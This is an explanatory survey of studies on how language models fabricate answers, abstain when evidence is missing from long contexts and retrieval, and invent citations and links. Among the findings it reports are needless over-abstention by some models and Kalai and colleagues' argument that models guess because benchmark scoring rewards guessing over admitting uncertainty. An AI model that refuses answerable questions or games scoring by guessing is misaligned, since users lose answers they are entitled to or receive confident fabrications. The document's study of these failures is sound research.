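According to Roig, once a phrase has been repeated a few times, another repetition becomes the most probable continuation. A model at temperature zero then keeps repeating the phrase, while a little randomness can break the loop. The figures fit this account, though they don't test it directly.

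Many developers set the temperature to zero in the hope of more factual answers, and the table gives good reason not to do so automatically. Roig also claims that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, the lowest fabrication rate came at one of the three higher settings. If temperature made no difference, that would happen in about three quarters of the combinations, or 67 or 68, so the result favors zero, if anything.

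### Did GLM 4.6 fail, or did its software?

Endless repetition cannot explain GLM 4.6's collapse. At 200K, fewer than 5% of the model's replies repeated endlessly, even at temperature zero, but accuracy was 48 points lower than at 128K. In the first paper, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 cut runaway replies from 184 to 4 out of 4,200, yet accuracy fell from 37% to 27%.

GLM 4.6's accuracy collapsed in the longest test, which nearly filled its window of about 200,000 tokens. Its training may have included too few texts of that length, which would fit the training-distance explanation, or the software running the model may have mishandled very long inputs.

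Software faults distorted other results in these studies. Roig ran the models in the March study with vLLM, an open-source program for running models on one's own hardware. On AMD machines at 32K, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers to 14.4% of the probes at three temperatures. On Nvidia machines, the rate was between 6.3% and 8.4%. Roig suspects the cause was the vLLM version, which was about two months older on the AMD machines. In the first paper, the two Llama 4 models produced nothing but replacement characters on AMD hardware and worked properly only on Nvidia's.

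The simplest possible fault is that the software silently cut off part of the input, as Ollama did with Willison's. That would explain the lost accuracy, but not why fabrication rose to 72%, unless the cut also removed the instructions. "Unknown" would still be the right reply to every probe, and the model would have fewer leases to confuse it. A wrong position-encoding setting is a better explanation, because it could affect every kind of answer.

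The collapse is at least repeatable. GLM 4.6 scored 34.3% at 200K in the first paper and 35.8% in Lewis's report, where it lost heavily on all three kinds of question:

| GLM 4.6, correct replies | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-document questions | 94.3% | 89.8% | 53.0% |
| Aggregation | 91.8% | 78.3% | 23.7% |
| Probes | 91.7% | 84.8% | 30.5% |

However, all three tests came from the same two collaborating companies, so a fault in their set-up could have recurred. GLM 4.7's steep fall does not show whether the set-up was at fault, because the two models could share a weakness or a software problem. Roig found generally consistent results across three makes of hardware, but all three ran vLLM, so a fault in vLLM could have affected them all. Sending the same questions to Z.ai's own service would be a better check.

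Three lengths are also too few to show where the collapse began. GLM 4.6 lost 0.8 points per 10,000 tokens between 32K and 128K, and 6.7 points per 10,000 tokens between 128K and 200K. The decline became steeper, but the model may have lost the 48 points in the second interval steadily or all at once at, say, 190,000 tokens.

### Newer models at the same lengths

The March study included no proprietary models, and Roig acknowledges that nobody had replicated its findings with a different method. Lewis's report only partly makes up for the lack of proprietary models. It does not provide the missing replication, because it uses the same benchmark and its publisher, the analyst firm Signal65, produced it in partnership with Kamiwaza. Signal65 had also lent Roig the Nvidia and AMD servers for the March study.

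Lewis's results nonetheless show how quickly such findings go out of date. In March, no model kept its fabrication rate below 10% at 200K, but in June 18 of 54 configurations did. At 200K, GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning scored 95.3%, only 2.6 points less than at 32K, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, both with reasoning on, scored 95.6% and 95.5%. On the 200K probes, GPT-5.4 was wrong 0.7% of the time and both Qwen versions 0.3%.

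GPT-5.4 Mini, the smaller and cheaper version, was less reliable. It scored 82.7% at 200,000 tokens and got 17% of the probes wrong. Lewis tested no Claude or Gemini models. OpenAI has since released several models, and 200,000 tokens is a fifth of the context window that leading models now offer. The RIKER results therefore do not show whether the best current models decline, or collapse, at 500,000 tokens or more.

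### A claimed threshold at 43% of the window

Wang, Min and Zou (January 2026) claim in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* to have found the exact point at which a model's performance collapses as its context grows. They present their work as a study of Qwen models but tested only Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024 with a window of 128K tokens. They report that its score holds steady until the context fills about 40% of the window, then falls by 45.5% before the window is half full. They put the threshold at 43.2%, or about 55,000 tokens, and advise users to stay below 40%.

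The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It rises with the number of words a reply shares with the reference answer and falls with extra words. The average was 0.565 when the input filled less than 40% of the context window and 0.278 when it filled more than 50%.

Wang and colleagues combined 500 questions about short Wikipedia passages, from the SQuAD collection, with 500 about long stories, from NarrativeQA. They left every text at its natural length, which avoids the side effects of blank space and missing passages. They argue that this gives stronger evidence of cause than cutting or padding texts. But they asked no question at two lengths, so a longer context always meant a different text and question. Their evidence for an effect of length is therefore weaker than evidence from a test that keeps the question fixed.

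The switch from one collection to the other cannot by itself cause a drop at 43%, because the stories cover lengths from 20% of the window upward. The type of story may change with length, though, because NarrativeQA contains both film scripts and books, and scripts tend to be shorter. If questions about books are harder, scores would fall at the lengths where most of the stories are books, even if context length itself had no effect.

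Wang and colleagues estimated the threshold with five methods. Four of them search for a local peak in the scores between 30% and 60% of the window, discard peaks followed by a recovery, and favor the one with the largest drop after it. The fifth sorts the data into bins by length and picks the best bin between 35% and 55%. None of the methods could have placed the threshold below 30% or above 60%.

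The five estimates lie between 41.8% and 45.0%. This agreement is weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues take it to be, because four of the methods share the same filter and all five use the same data. Measuring the drop from a peak also exaggerates it, because a peak is partly luck and later scores would probably be lower anyway.

Their treatment of extreme scores is a more serious problem. Before searching for the threshold, they removed every reply with an F1 of exactly 0 or 1. Their scoring rules give a 1 to any reply that contains the reference answer, so this removed the clearly correct replies along with the complete failures. They located the threshold using only the replies in between. This method would miss a change from correct answers to completely wrong ones as contexts grew longer.

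Wang and colleagues also calculate a theoretical threshold of 49% of the window, close to the one they measured. They base it on how Qwen models encode positions, and treat this encoding as repeating every 62,832 tokens. Their formula multiplies this period by a factor of 0.4 to 0.5, but they leave the factor out to get 49%. Including it would put the threshold between 19% and 24% of the window.

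The data don't clearly distinguish a cliff from a steep slope. Taken at face value, the average scores are evidence against a steady decline across the whole window, because they hardly varied with length below 40% or above 50% of it and fell in between. But that interval spans about 12,800 tokens, and some intervals of this width contained as few as 20 questions. A sudden drop at 55,000 tokens would look much the same as an even decline from 51,000 to 64,000. The definition of a cliff requires a fall of more than 30% from one length to the next but sets no limit on the distance between them, so a gentle slope would qualify if the lengths were far enough apart.

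Other results suggest that 40% is not a general limit. By 32,000 tokens, well below the claimed threshold, Qwen2.5-7B had lost about half of its NoLiMa score but far less of its score on RULER's document questions. The point at which a model starts to fail evidently depends on the task. GLM 4.6 still answered 85.8% of Roig's questions correctly at 128K tokens, when its window was about two thirds full.

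### How to tell a cliff from a slope

A tester could find out whether GLM 4.6 declines gradually or collapses suddenly by asking it the same 1,000 single-document questions at ten context lengths, from 128,000 to 200,000 tokens in steps of 8,000. Only documents unrelated to the questions would be added to lengthen the context. In Lewis's results, the model lost 37 points on such questions over this range. If the decline were even, the model would lose about 4 points at each step. If it were sudden, most of the loss would occur within one or two steps. Each score would have a margin of error of about 3 points, but using the same questions at every length would make the steps easier to compare.

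The tester should also record the context length at which each question first fails, because a gradual decline in the average can hide abrupt failures on individual questions. If most questions fail at the same length, the model or its software has probably reached a limit. The tester could then repeat the run with other software and with Z.ai's own service. If the collapse happened only under vLLM, the software would be at fault.

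For Qwen2.5-7B, the tester would need to keep the stories and questions fixed and vary only the surrounding text. The tester should count every reply, including those that score 0 or 1, and search the whole context window. The tester could then fit a smooth curve and a sudden step to the scores on half of the questions, and see which better predicts the scores on the other half.

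## What models do when the evidence is missing

RIKER's probes are questions about things that no document contains. A model in a RAG system is in the same position whenever the search misses the evidence, even if the answer is somewhere in the company's files. Suppose a search for the notice period in the Halden contract returns five contracts with other suppliers. The model can abstain, or it can answer from what it learned in training, which often works for public facts but is hopeless for a private contract. It can also build an answer from nearby passages, such as the 30 days that two of the other suppliers agreed to.

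When the evidence is missing, the best response depends on the user. The model should decline to answer an employee who asks about a contract, but someone who asks for the capital of Peru would rather get "Lima" than be told that the files don't mention it. Researchers disagree on whether to reward correct answers from memory, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Relevant passages without the answer

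Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted questions by whether the passages supplied with them were enough to answer them. They call a context sufficient if a plausible answer follows from it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with a question that asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN as the laboratory is sufficient, but one that only covers the usual causes of the error is not, even though it is relevant. A passage that named the wrong laboratory would also be sufficient, because the answer does not have to be true.

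People labelled 115 deliberately difficult questions this way, and judged the context sufficient for 63 and insufficient for 52. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers for five models from 2024.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
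| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Claude gave the fewest wrong answers when it had the evidence, but when the evidence was missing, it gave more than twice as many as GPT-4o. Each question counts for about two points, so the smaller differences mean little.

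On three larger question sets, the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from memory, and some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the passages supplied one of two needed facts and the model already knew the other. A system that abstained whenever the evidence was incomplete would lose all of these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead decided when to abstain by combining a rating of whether the context was sufficient with the model's confidence. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10%.

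Models abstained less when given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Much of this drop is desirable, because documents let a model answer questions it could not answer before, but wrong answers also increased. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma was wrong on 10.2% of questions without documents and on 66.1% when the documents were insufficient.

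The first figure covers all questions, while the second covers only those the documents could not answer, which may be harder. Difficulty cannot explain the whole rise, though. In each of the three sets, the documents were insufficient to answer at least 22.6% of the questions. Even if Gemma had made all its errors without documents on those questions, it would have been wrong on at most 45% of them.

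Training a model to abstain proved difficult. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, changing the answer to "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, abstention fell from 9.2% to 2% and wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%. This may be because roughly 700 of the training examples still taught the model to answer without enough evidence. About 56% of the HotpotQA questions the researchers drew from had insufficient context, or some 1,100 in 2,000, and only 400 had their answers changed.

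### The same question with its evidence removed

Questions with insufficient context may differ from those with sufficient context in ways other than the missing evidence. Setiawan (2026) avoided this problem in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* by asking three small open-weight models the same questions with different sets of five passages. When instructed to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions whose evidence Setiawan had removed.

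Setiawan then changed the answer in the passage that contained it. For example, Anne Archer replaced Tami Lynn in a passage about who sang a certain song. When the models received the altered passage alongside four others that did not contain the answer, with the same instruction to abstain, they answered 41.6% of the questions. Of those responses, 63% repeated the substituted answer and 3% were correct.

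The models were following their instructions, although Setiawan counts every answer here as a failure. The prompt told them to use only the supplied passages, and one of those passages gave a plausible answer. The context was sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. An instruction to abstain when information is missing does not require the model to check whether the information is true. To catch the false passages, Setiawan compared each answer with one the model gave from memory and discarded the original if the two conflicted. This cut the answer rate to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. The check could not work for the Halden contract because the model has no memory of it.

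The search method can also affect how often a model abstains. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three collections. With a search that partly matches by meaning, the model abstained on 76.7% of the questions and answered 12.8% wrongly. With a search for exact words and logical combinations of them, it abstained on 82.8% and answered 8.3% wrongly. The suggested reason is that a search for exact words can return no results, which is a clearer sign of missing evidence than a page of near matches.

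### Questions about things newer than the documents

A model can still answer from what it learned in training after the relevant passage is removed from its context. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) therefore asked about features of the video game Minecraft that were too new to appear in the documents or, as far as published training dates show, in the models' training data. Their system could search a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025. They tested 27 models on 700 questions that this copy could answer and 300 about later additions.

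One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the old wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working without documents, invented a value of eight. Qwen3 32B stated that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so would provide zero points. Thakur and colleagues call this last kind of reply a premise denial and count it as an error, because an item missing from an old document may still exist. In the Halden example, a premise denial would be "the company has no contract with Halden".

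A single search made models abstain correctly more often in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. This seems to contradict Joren and colleagues, but they measured abstention across answerable and unanswerable questions together, while every abstention here was correct. Search results that listed the other kinds of armour may also have made the missing evidence easier to detect. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, abstained on the copper armour question once it had the search results.

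More searching undid part of this gain. When models could request up to two more rounds of passages, correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 combinations, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Returning ten passages instead of five also lowered abstention. Developers who add search rounds may therefore get more unsupported answers to questions that searching cannot answer.

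Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. Reasoning did not reliably help models abstain either. Without documents, turning it on lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, by an average of 14 points, and in most of the lost cases the models denied the question's premise instead of abstaining. *EARS* (2026) describes a similar result from the 2025 test AbstentionBench, in which strong reasoning models often answered when they should have abstained.

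The findings on reasoning and release date depend on the strict scoring. Both changed when Thakur and colleagues counted premise denials as abstentions, but the findings on search did not. The strict rule seems right for the copper armour question, because "zero points" is false however the model reached it.

### When documents get in the way of memory

The Russian company Yandex found that when its model was asked about a well-known fact, it often failed to ignore passages that didn't contain the answer. Yandex's technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes training on long documents and questions that those documents answered. This improved scores on standard long-context tests, but the model came to rely too heavily on whatever documents it received.

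Yandex asked a model the same factual questions with and without related documents that did not contain the answer. The documents lowered scores by 30% to 40%. Yandex then added training examples in which the documents were irrelevant to the question, and the drop shrank to 10%. These are relative losses, and Yandex does not give the underlying scores. If the model answered 60% of the questions correctly without documents, it would have answered 36% to 42% correctly with them before the extra training and 54% after it.

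Ponnusamy and colleagues found almost no loss, but their filler was unrelated to the questions, whereas Yandex chose documents on the same subject. Yandex's test may also exaggerate the problem. Each prompt began with four solved examples. In the version with documents, every example came with a document that contained its answer, which suggested that the last question's answer would be in its documents too.

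The remedy is specific and takes few resources, but the only evidence for it is the developer's test of its own model. That test rewarded correct answers from memory, so it does not show whether the same training would help a model abstain on a question about a private contract, which it could not answer from memory.

### The price of caution

Models can also abstain too much. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use retrieved passages, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate of needless abstention (25.9%), followed by the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B (21.3%). *KGHaluBench* (2026), which supplied no documents, found that GPT-5 mini declined about half of its questions. In the same test, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each answered 38.8% of the questions acceptably. Llama was wrong on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained on most of the rest and Gemma almost never did.

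Abstaining more often reduces errors only if a model abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three commercial RAG products. CustomGPT.ai abstained on 11.1% of questions, OpenAI's product on 3.3% and Google's on 0.2%. When they answered, they were right 97.5%, 98.0% and 97.0% of the time, respectively. That works out to about 2.2 wrong answers per 100 questions for CustomGPT.ai, 1.9 for OpenAI and 3.0 for Google. CustomGPT.ai abstained more than three times as often as OpenAI's product but didn't give fewer wrong answers.

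Many developers try to stop models from inventing answers by adding a warning to the prompt. In a test with only 50 questions and a short context, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that such a warning stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering questions they should have declined, but also made them decline 10% of the answerable ones. A larger study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows that this drawback can grow as the context gets longer.

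### "Don't make it up" in a full window

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) hid invented facts in the novels of Honoré de Balzac, summarising parts of the novels to reach the required length. They tested four low-cost models at ten lengths, from 10% to 100% of the context window. The facts were in a single paragraph, which they placed at ten different depths. Of the 30 questions in each quiz, some asked for a stated fact, some required an inference from the facts, and the rest asked about things that the text did not contain. Faithfulness, their score for this last kind, is the share of questions on which the model invented nothing.

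Each model took every quiz with each of two prompts. Both prompts told the model that if the text did not state an answer, it should give the most logical one that followed clearly from the text. Only the second told it to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was absent, and it ended with "Don't make it up." The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the option to abstain and the warning.

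The table shows scores with the window full, first without the warning and then with it.

| Model | Window | Stated facts | Inferences | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1M | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272K | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175K | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128K | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |

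The warning had a large effect only on GPT-5 mini. In a full context window, it raised the model's faithfulness by 17 points and lowered its score on stated facts by the same amount. Averaged over all lengths, faithfulness rose almost as much, by 15.7 points, but the score on stated facts fell by only 6.1 points.

Whether the warning is worth using depends on how often the evidence is missing. Suppose GPT-5 mini performs as in the table and the evidence is missing for 10 of 100 questions. The warning then prevents 1.7 invented answers (17% of 10) and loses 15.3 correct ones (17% of 90), so it is worth using only if an invented answer does more than nine times as much harm as a missing one. If the evidence is missing for 50 of the questions, the warning prevents 8.5 invented answers and loses 8.5 correct ones. The warning may also turn some wrong answers into abstentions when the evidence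 is present, which this calculation leaves out.

The study includes 872 quizzes and 26,160 answers, but each full-window score in the table comes from only ten quizzes, which differ only in where the facts appear. A model also answers all 30 questions in one reply, so a single bad reply can produce many errors.

This matters most in the second part of the study, where Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through a full window in nine different patterns. GPT-5 mini found all ten when they were spread evenly and none in one pattern that clustered them in the middle. With the warning, it also found none in two more patterns. It still scored 100% for faithfulness on all three, apparently because it answered "Not mentioned" to every question. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili caution that a high faithfulness score can hide this behaviour.

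They also report odds of about 1 in 100,000 that chance explains the difference between ten correct answers and none. That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but they came from one reply. The result also doesn't support their view that scattering the facts caused the failure, because GPT-5 mini did far better when the facts were spread evenly than when they were clustered in the middle. The position of the facts is a simpler explanation for this model.

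GPT-5 mini also graded all the answers, including its own. A person checked 60 of the grades and agreed with 59, so the grading is unlikely to be badly wrong, but that sample is too small to detect a slight bias toward one model. Such a bias is unlikely to explain GPT-5 mini's results, because it would have to favour the model on faithfulness and penalise it on stated facts.

### Why guessing pays

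*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models guess because developers reward them for it. The argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

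Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but most tests discourage it. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn nothing, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented claims. Search does not remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

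They propose telling the model in each question how confident it must be. For a confidence threshold $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and an abstention scores zero. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of one point, and a threshold of 90% gives nine.

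When the two hypothetical systems answered questions about the Halden files, System A gave 50 correct answers and 7 false ones, and System B gave 64 correct answers and 30 false ones. With one point for each correct answer and no penalty for false ones, B scores higher, 64 to 50. Subtracting a point for each false answer puts A ahead, 43 to 34.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* extends the argument to training on human ratings. People often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their preferences learns to sound confident, and using other models as judges makes this worse. The paper also notes that models overestimate their chance of being right, which limits how much a penalty for wrong answers can help. Suppose the threshold for answering is 75%, so a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three. A model that is 80% confident will answer,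 but if it is right only 60% of the time, it will lose 0.6 points per question on average.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, find a measurement problem in research on hallucination. Only 35% of the papers they examined define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, a definition that excludes admissions of uncertainty. Their experiments show that some wrong answers become correct when the tester rewords the question. In those cases the model had learned the fact but failed to produce it. A penalty for wrong answers might lead the model to abstain, but rewording the question would recover the answer.

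The incentive argument also does not explain why models differ. Developers compete on much the same benchmarks, yet GPT-5 mini declined to answer half the questions in *KGHaluBench* and Gemma 2 9B almost none. Kalai and colleagues prove that common scoring rules favour guessing, but they do not measure how much those rules have shaped any particular model. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and compare how they respond when the evidence is missing.

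### From missed evidence to invented answers

How often users receive an invented answer depends on the search as well as the model. If the search misses the evidence for 10% of questions and the model invents an answer to 25% of those, users receive invented answers to 2.5% of all questions (0.10 × 0.25). If the search misses 30%, the share rises to 7.5% with the same model. These figures exclude answers the model invents when the evidence is in the context.

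A miss rate of 10% is realistic, since the search in *DeclineCraft* failed to return the target passage for 9% of the answerable questions. The fabrication rate is harder to choose. In Joren and colleagues' test, 15% to 40% of answers were wrong when the context was insufficient. At a miss rate of 10%, that would amount to 1.5% to 4% of all answers. The rates in RIKER varied far more between models.

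The calculation assumes that the model's fabrication rate doesn't depend on how many questions the search misses or which ones. That may not hold, because a search is likely to miss the evidence when many other passages resemble it, and those passages also give the model material for a plausible wrong answer. If the fabrication rate rose to 40% as the miss rate rose to 30%, 12% of all answers would be invented instead of 7.5%.

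The rates can also move in opposite directions. Returning more passages should reduce misses, but in *DeclineCraft* it made models abstain less. If returning more passages cut the miss rate from 10% to 6% but raised the fabrication rate from 25% to 40%, the share of invented answers would barely change, from 2.5% to 2.4%. A developer should therefore measure both rates again after each change to the search.

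## Fabricated citations, links and software packages

People often ask a model for sources so that they can check its answer, but a model can guess a source as easily as any other fact. An invented source may do more harm than an invented answer because it makes the answer look already checked. Several teams have looked up references that models produced, and their estimates of how many are false range from a few percent to more than half, largely because they count different errors.

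### Four kinds of false reference

Language models sometimes invent references. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal and page numbers. This paper does not exist, although some of the authors' names, the start of the title and the journal's name come from real works.

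Other references distort a real work. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a paper from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that cites a real study, *MuSR*, but omits two of its authors, adds someone else and gives the wrong conference and year.

A correct reference may still fail to support the claim attached to it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues had scientists question a model about the scientists' own papers. In one answer, the model reported differences of up to 16% between a simulation and an experiment, when the correct range was 1% to 14%.

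The same model cited page 13 of a ten-page article, and a table 19 where there were only four tables. In both cases the source was real and the model had received text from it, but the cited page or table did not exist. The invented "clause 12.3" in the Halden example is the same kind of error.

Each kind of error needs a different check. A reader can catch an invented paper by searching for its title, but has to compare every author, date and venue to find a distorted reference, and has to read the source to find an unsupported claim.

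### References that models write

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) is one of the largest audits of references written by models. Naser asked ten commercial models for references in four fields and collected 69,557. Software then searched three databases for the closest real publication to each reference and scored the match from 0 to 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year.

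Naser classed every reference that scored below 80 as hallucinated. At that threshold, 41.7% of all references counted as hallucinated, and the rate for individual models ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. At a threshold of 65, the overall rate was 17.4%, and the rate for individual models ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%.

The lower figures are probably closer to the share of papers that don't exist. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, that model judged 71 to be real. The higher figures may still matter to someone who needs every detail to be right. The threshold also changes the ranking. Kimi K2.5 is sixth of the ten models on the strict threshold and last on the looser one.

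Newer models did not always do better. Under the strict threshold, the rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o mini to 11.4% for GPT-5 mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Most of the ten models were small or cheap, and none was among the leading models of late 2026.

Models also got more references wrong in structural engineering, which has a much smaller presence online, than in AI and language processing (50.1% versus 26.6%). Niimi similarly found that GPT-4.1 reproduced references more accurately the more often other works had cited them, and almost word for word above about 1,200 citations.

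Naser also reports error rates of 74.1% when models were asked for recent work and 55.0% when they were asked for classic work. Both exceed the overall rate of 41.7%, so they must cover only part of the sample or contain a mistake. The finding that models do worse on recent work is more believable than the figures, because it held for all ten models.

### References that reach print and court

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Its software flagged references that it could not find on the web or in databases, and its staff confirmed that 100 of them were probably invented. These appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Ansari sorted the 100 references by type.

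*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper released in September 2026, examined 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021. Software flagged 464 as suspicious, and the researchers looked these up by hand. They confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

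Thirty is a minimum because the team followed up only 904 of the 73,968 references that the software could not match to a record at the ACM, the publisher that supplied the data. Those 904 were the ones that appeared to cite a computing education venue, so the team would have missed an invented article in a psychology journal.

Software that matches references to publishers' records also raises many false alarms. Denny and colleagues checked 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases the reference was correct and the publisher's data was wrong. This is a good reason to distrust audits that rely on automatic matching alone, including much larger ones. Denny and colleagues cite an estimate by Zhao and colleagues of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across four archives of papers. It is based on the rise in unmatched references since language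 models became common, so nobody has confirmed the individual cases.

Fabricated references have also reached courts and governments. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) recalls *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court sanctioned a New York attorney for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Ansari mentions an Australian government report for which the consultancy Deloitte refunded A$98,000. Such cases show the consequences false references can have, but not how often they occur, because the cases become known only when someone looks the references up.

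### Why one audit finds 6% and another 66%

Naser calls only 6% of the bad references outright fabrications, and concludes that models mostly distort real papers. Ansari puts total fabrication at 66% and concludes that they mostly invent. Two smaller samples fall in between:

| Source of the references | Bad references | Wholly invented |
|---|---|---|
| Naser: replies from ten models | 29,028 | 6% |
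| Niimi: replies from GPT-4.1 | 85 | 20% |
| Denny and colleagues: published papers | 30 | 43% |
| Ansari: published papers | 100 | 66% |

Much of the gap comes from the definitions. Naser's count of bad references includes those that scored 65 to 79, most of which are probably real papers. They make up 58.3% of that count, and excluding them raises the share of fabrications from 6% to 14%.

Naser's criterion for fabrication is also very strict, because it requires a score below 30 and a matching year alone is worth 20 points. An invented title therefore doesn't count as fabricated if it shares a sixth of its words with the title of any real paper from the same year. If it shares half of them, it scores 50, and Naser counts it as a corrupted version of a real title.

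Ansari's examples include "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments", attributed to John Smith and Jane Doe. Ansari rightly calls it a total fabrication, yet it could easily score above 30 because its words are so common in titles.

Naser's scoring can also be too generous. A correct title and year add up to 80 points, so a reference counts as confirmed even if every author is wrong. Denny and colleagues found such a reference and count it as hallucinated. It credits a real 2023 paper on AI code generation to three prominent researchers who did not write it.

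The samples also come from different stages of writing. Naser counted every reference the models produced, whereas Ansari's references had already passed the authors and three to five expert reviewers, and GPTZero had selected them. Authors may have corrected some distorted references, and software that flags references it cannot find may miss those with only small errors. Both effects would raise the share of wholly invented references in Ansari's sample. The reviewers probably had less effect, since they missed a reference whose authors were listed as "Firstname Lastname and Others".

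Ansari was also the only person to sort the 100 references, and the categories are not clearly separated. By definition, a total fabrication has nothing in common with any real work, but some references in that category carry the identifier of a real, unrelated paper. Ansari's claim that all 100 combine several kinds of error means little, because the method assigned two categories to every reference.

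Neither percentage measures how likely a given reference is to be false. Outright fabrications make up about 2.5% of all the references in Naser's sample. Ansari's data does not include the number of genuine references in the papers, so the equivalent figure cannot be calculated.

### Links and the claims attached to them

A model that searches the web receives real addresses, but it may still cite false ones. In April 2026 Rao and colleagues reported on links from ten systems, all based on models from 2025 or earlier. They called a link dead if it returned an error or did not respond, and hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, also had no copy of it.

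Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links were dead and 3.0% to 13.3% were hallucinated. A research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, had the highest rate of both. Only 3.5% of the links from OpenAI's research agent were hallucinated, so long research does not always produce a high rate.

The abstract gives a total of 53,090 links, but the counts listed for the ten systems add up to 23,269. Rao and colleagues also call their hallucination rates lower bounds. This is doubtful, because their method counts a link to a real page as invented if the page has since disappeared and the archive never saved it, which inflates the rate.

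Models can avoid most dead links by testing each address as they write. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that does this, and the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because websites blocked it. It also did little for the much smaller GPT-5 nano, which kept generating links the tool had already rejected.

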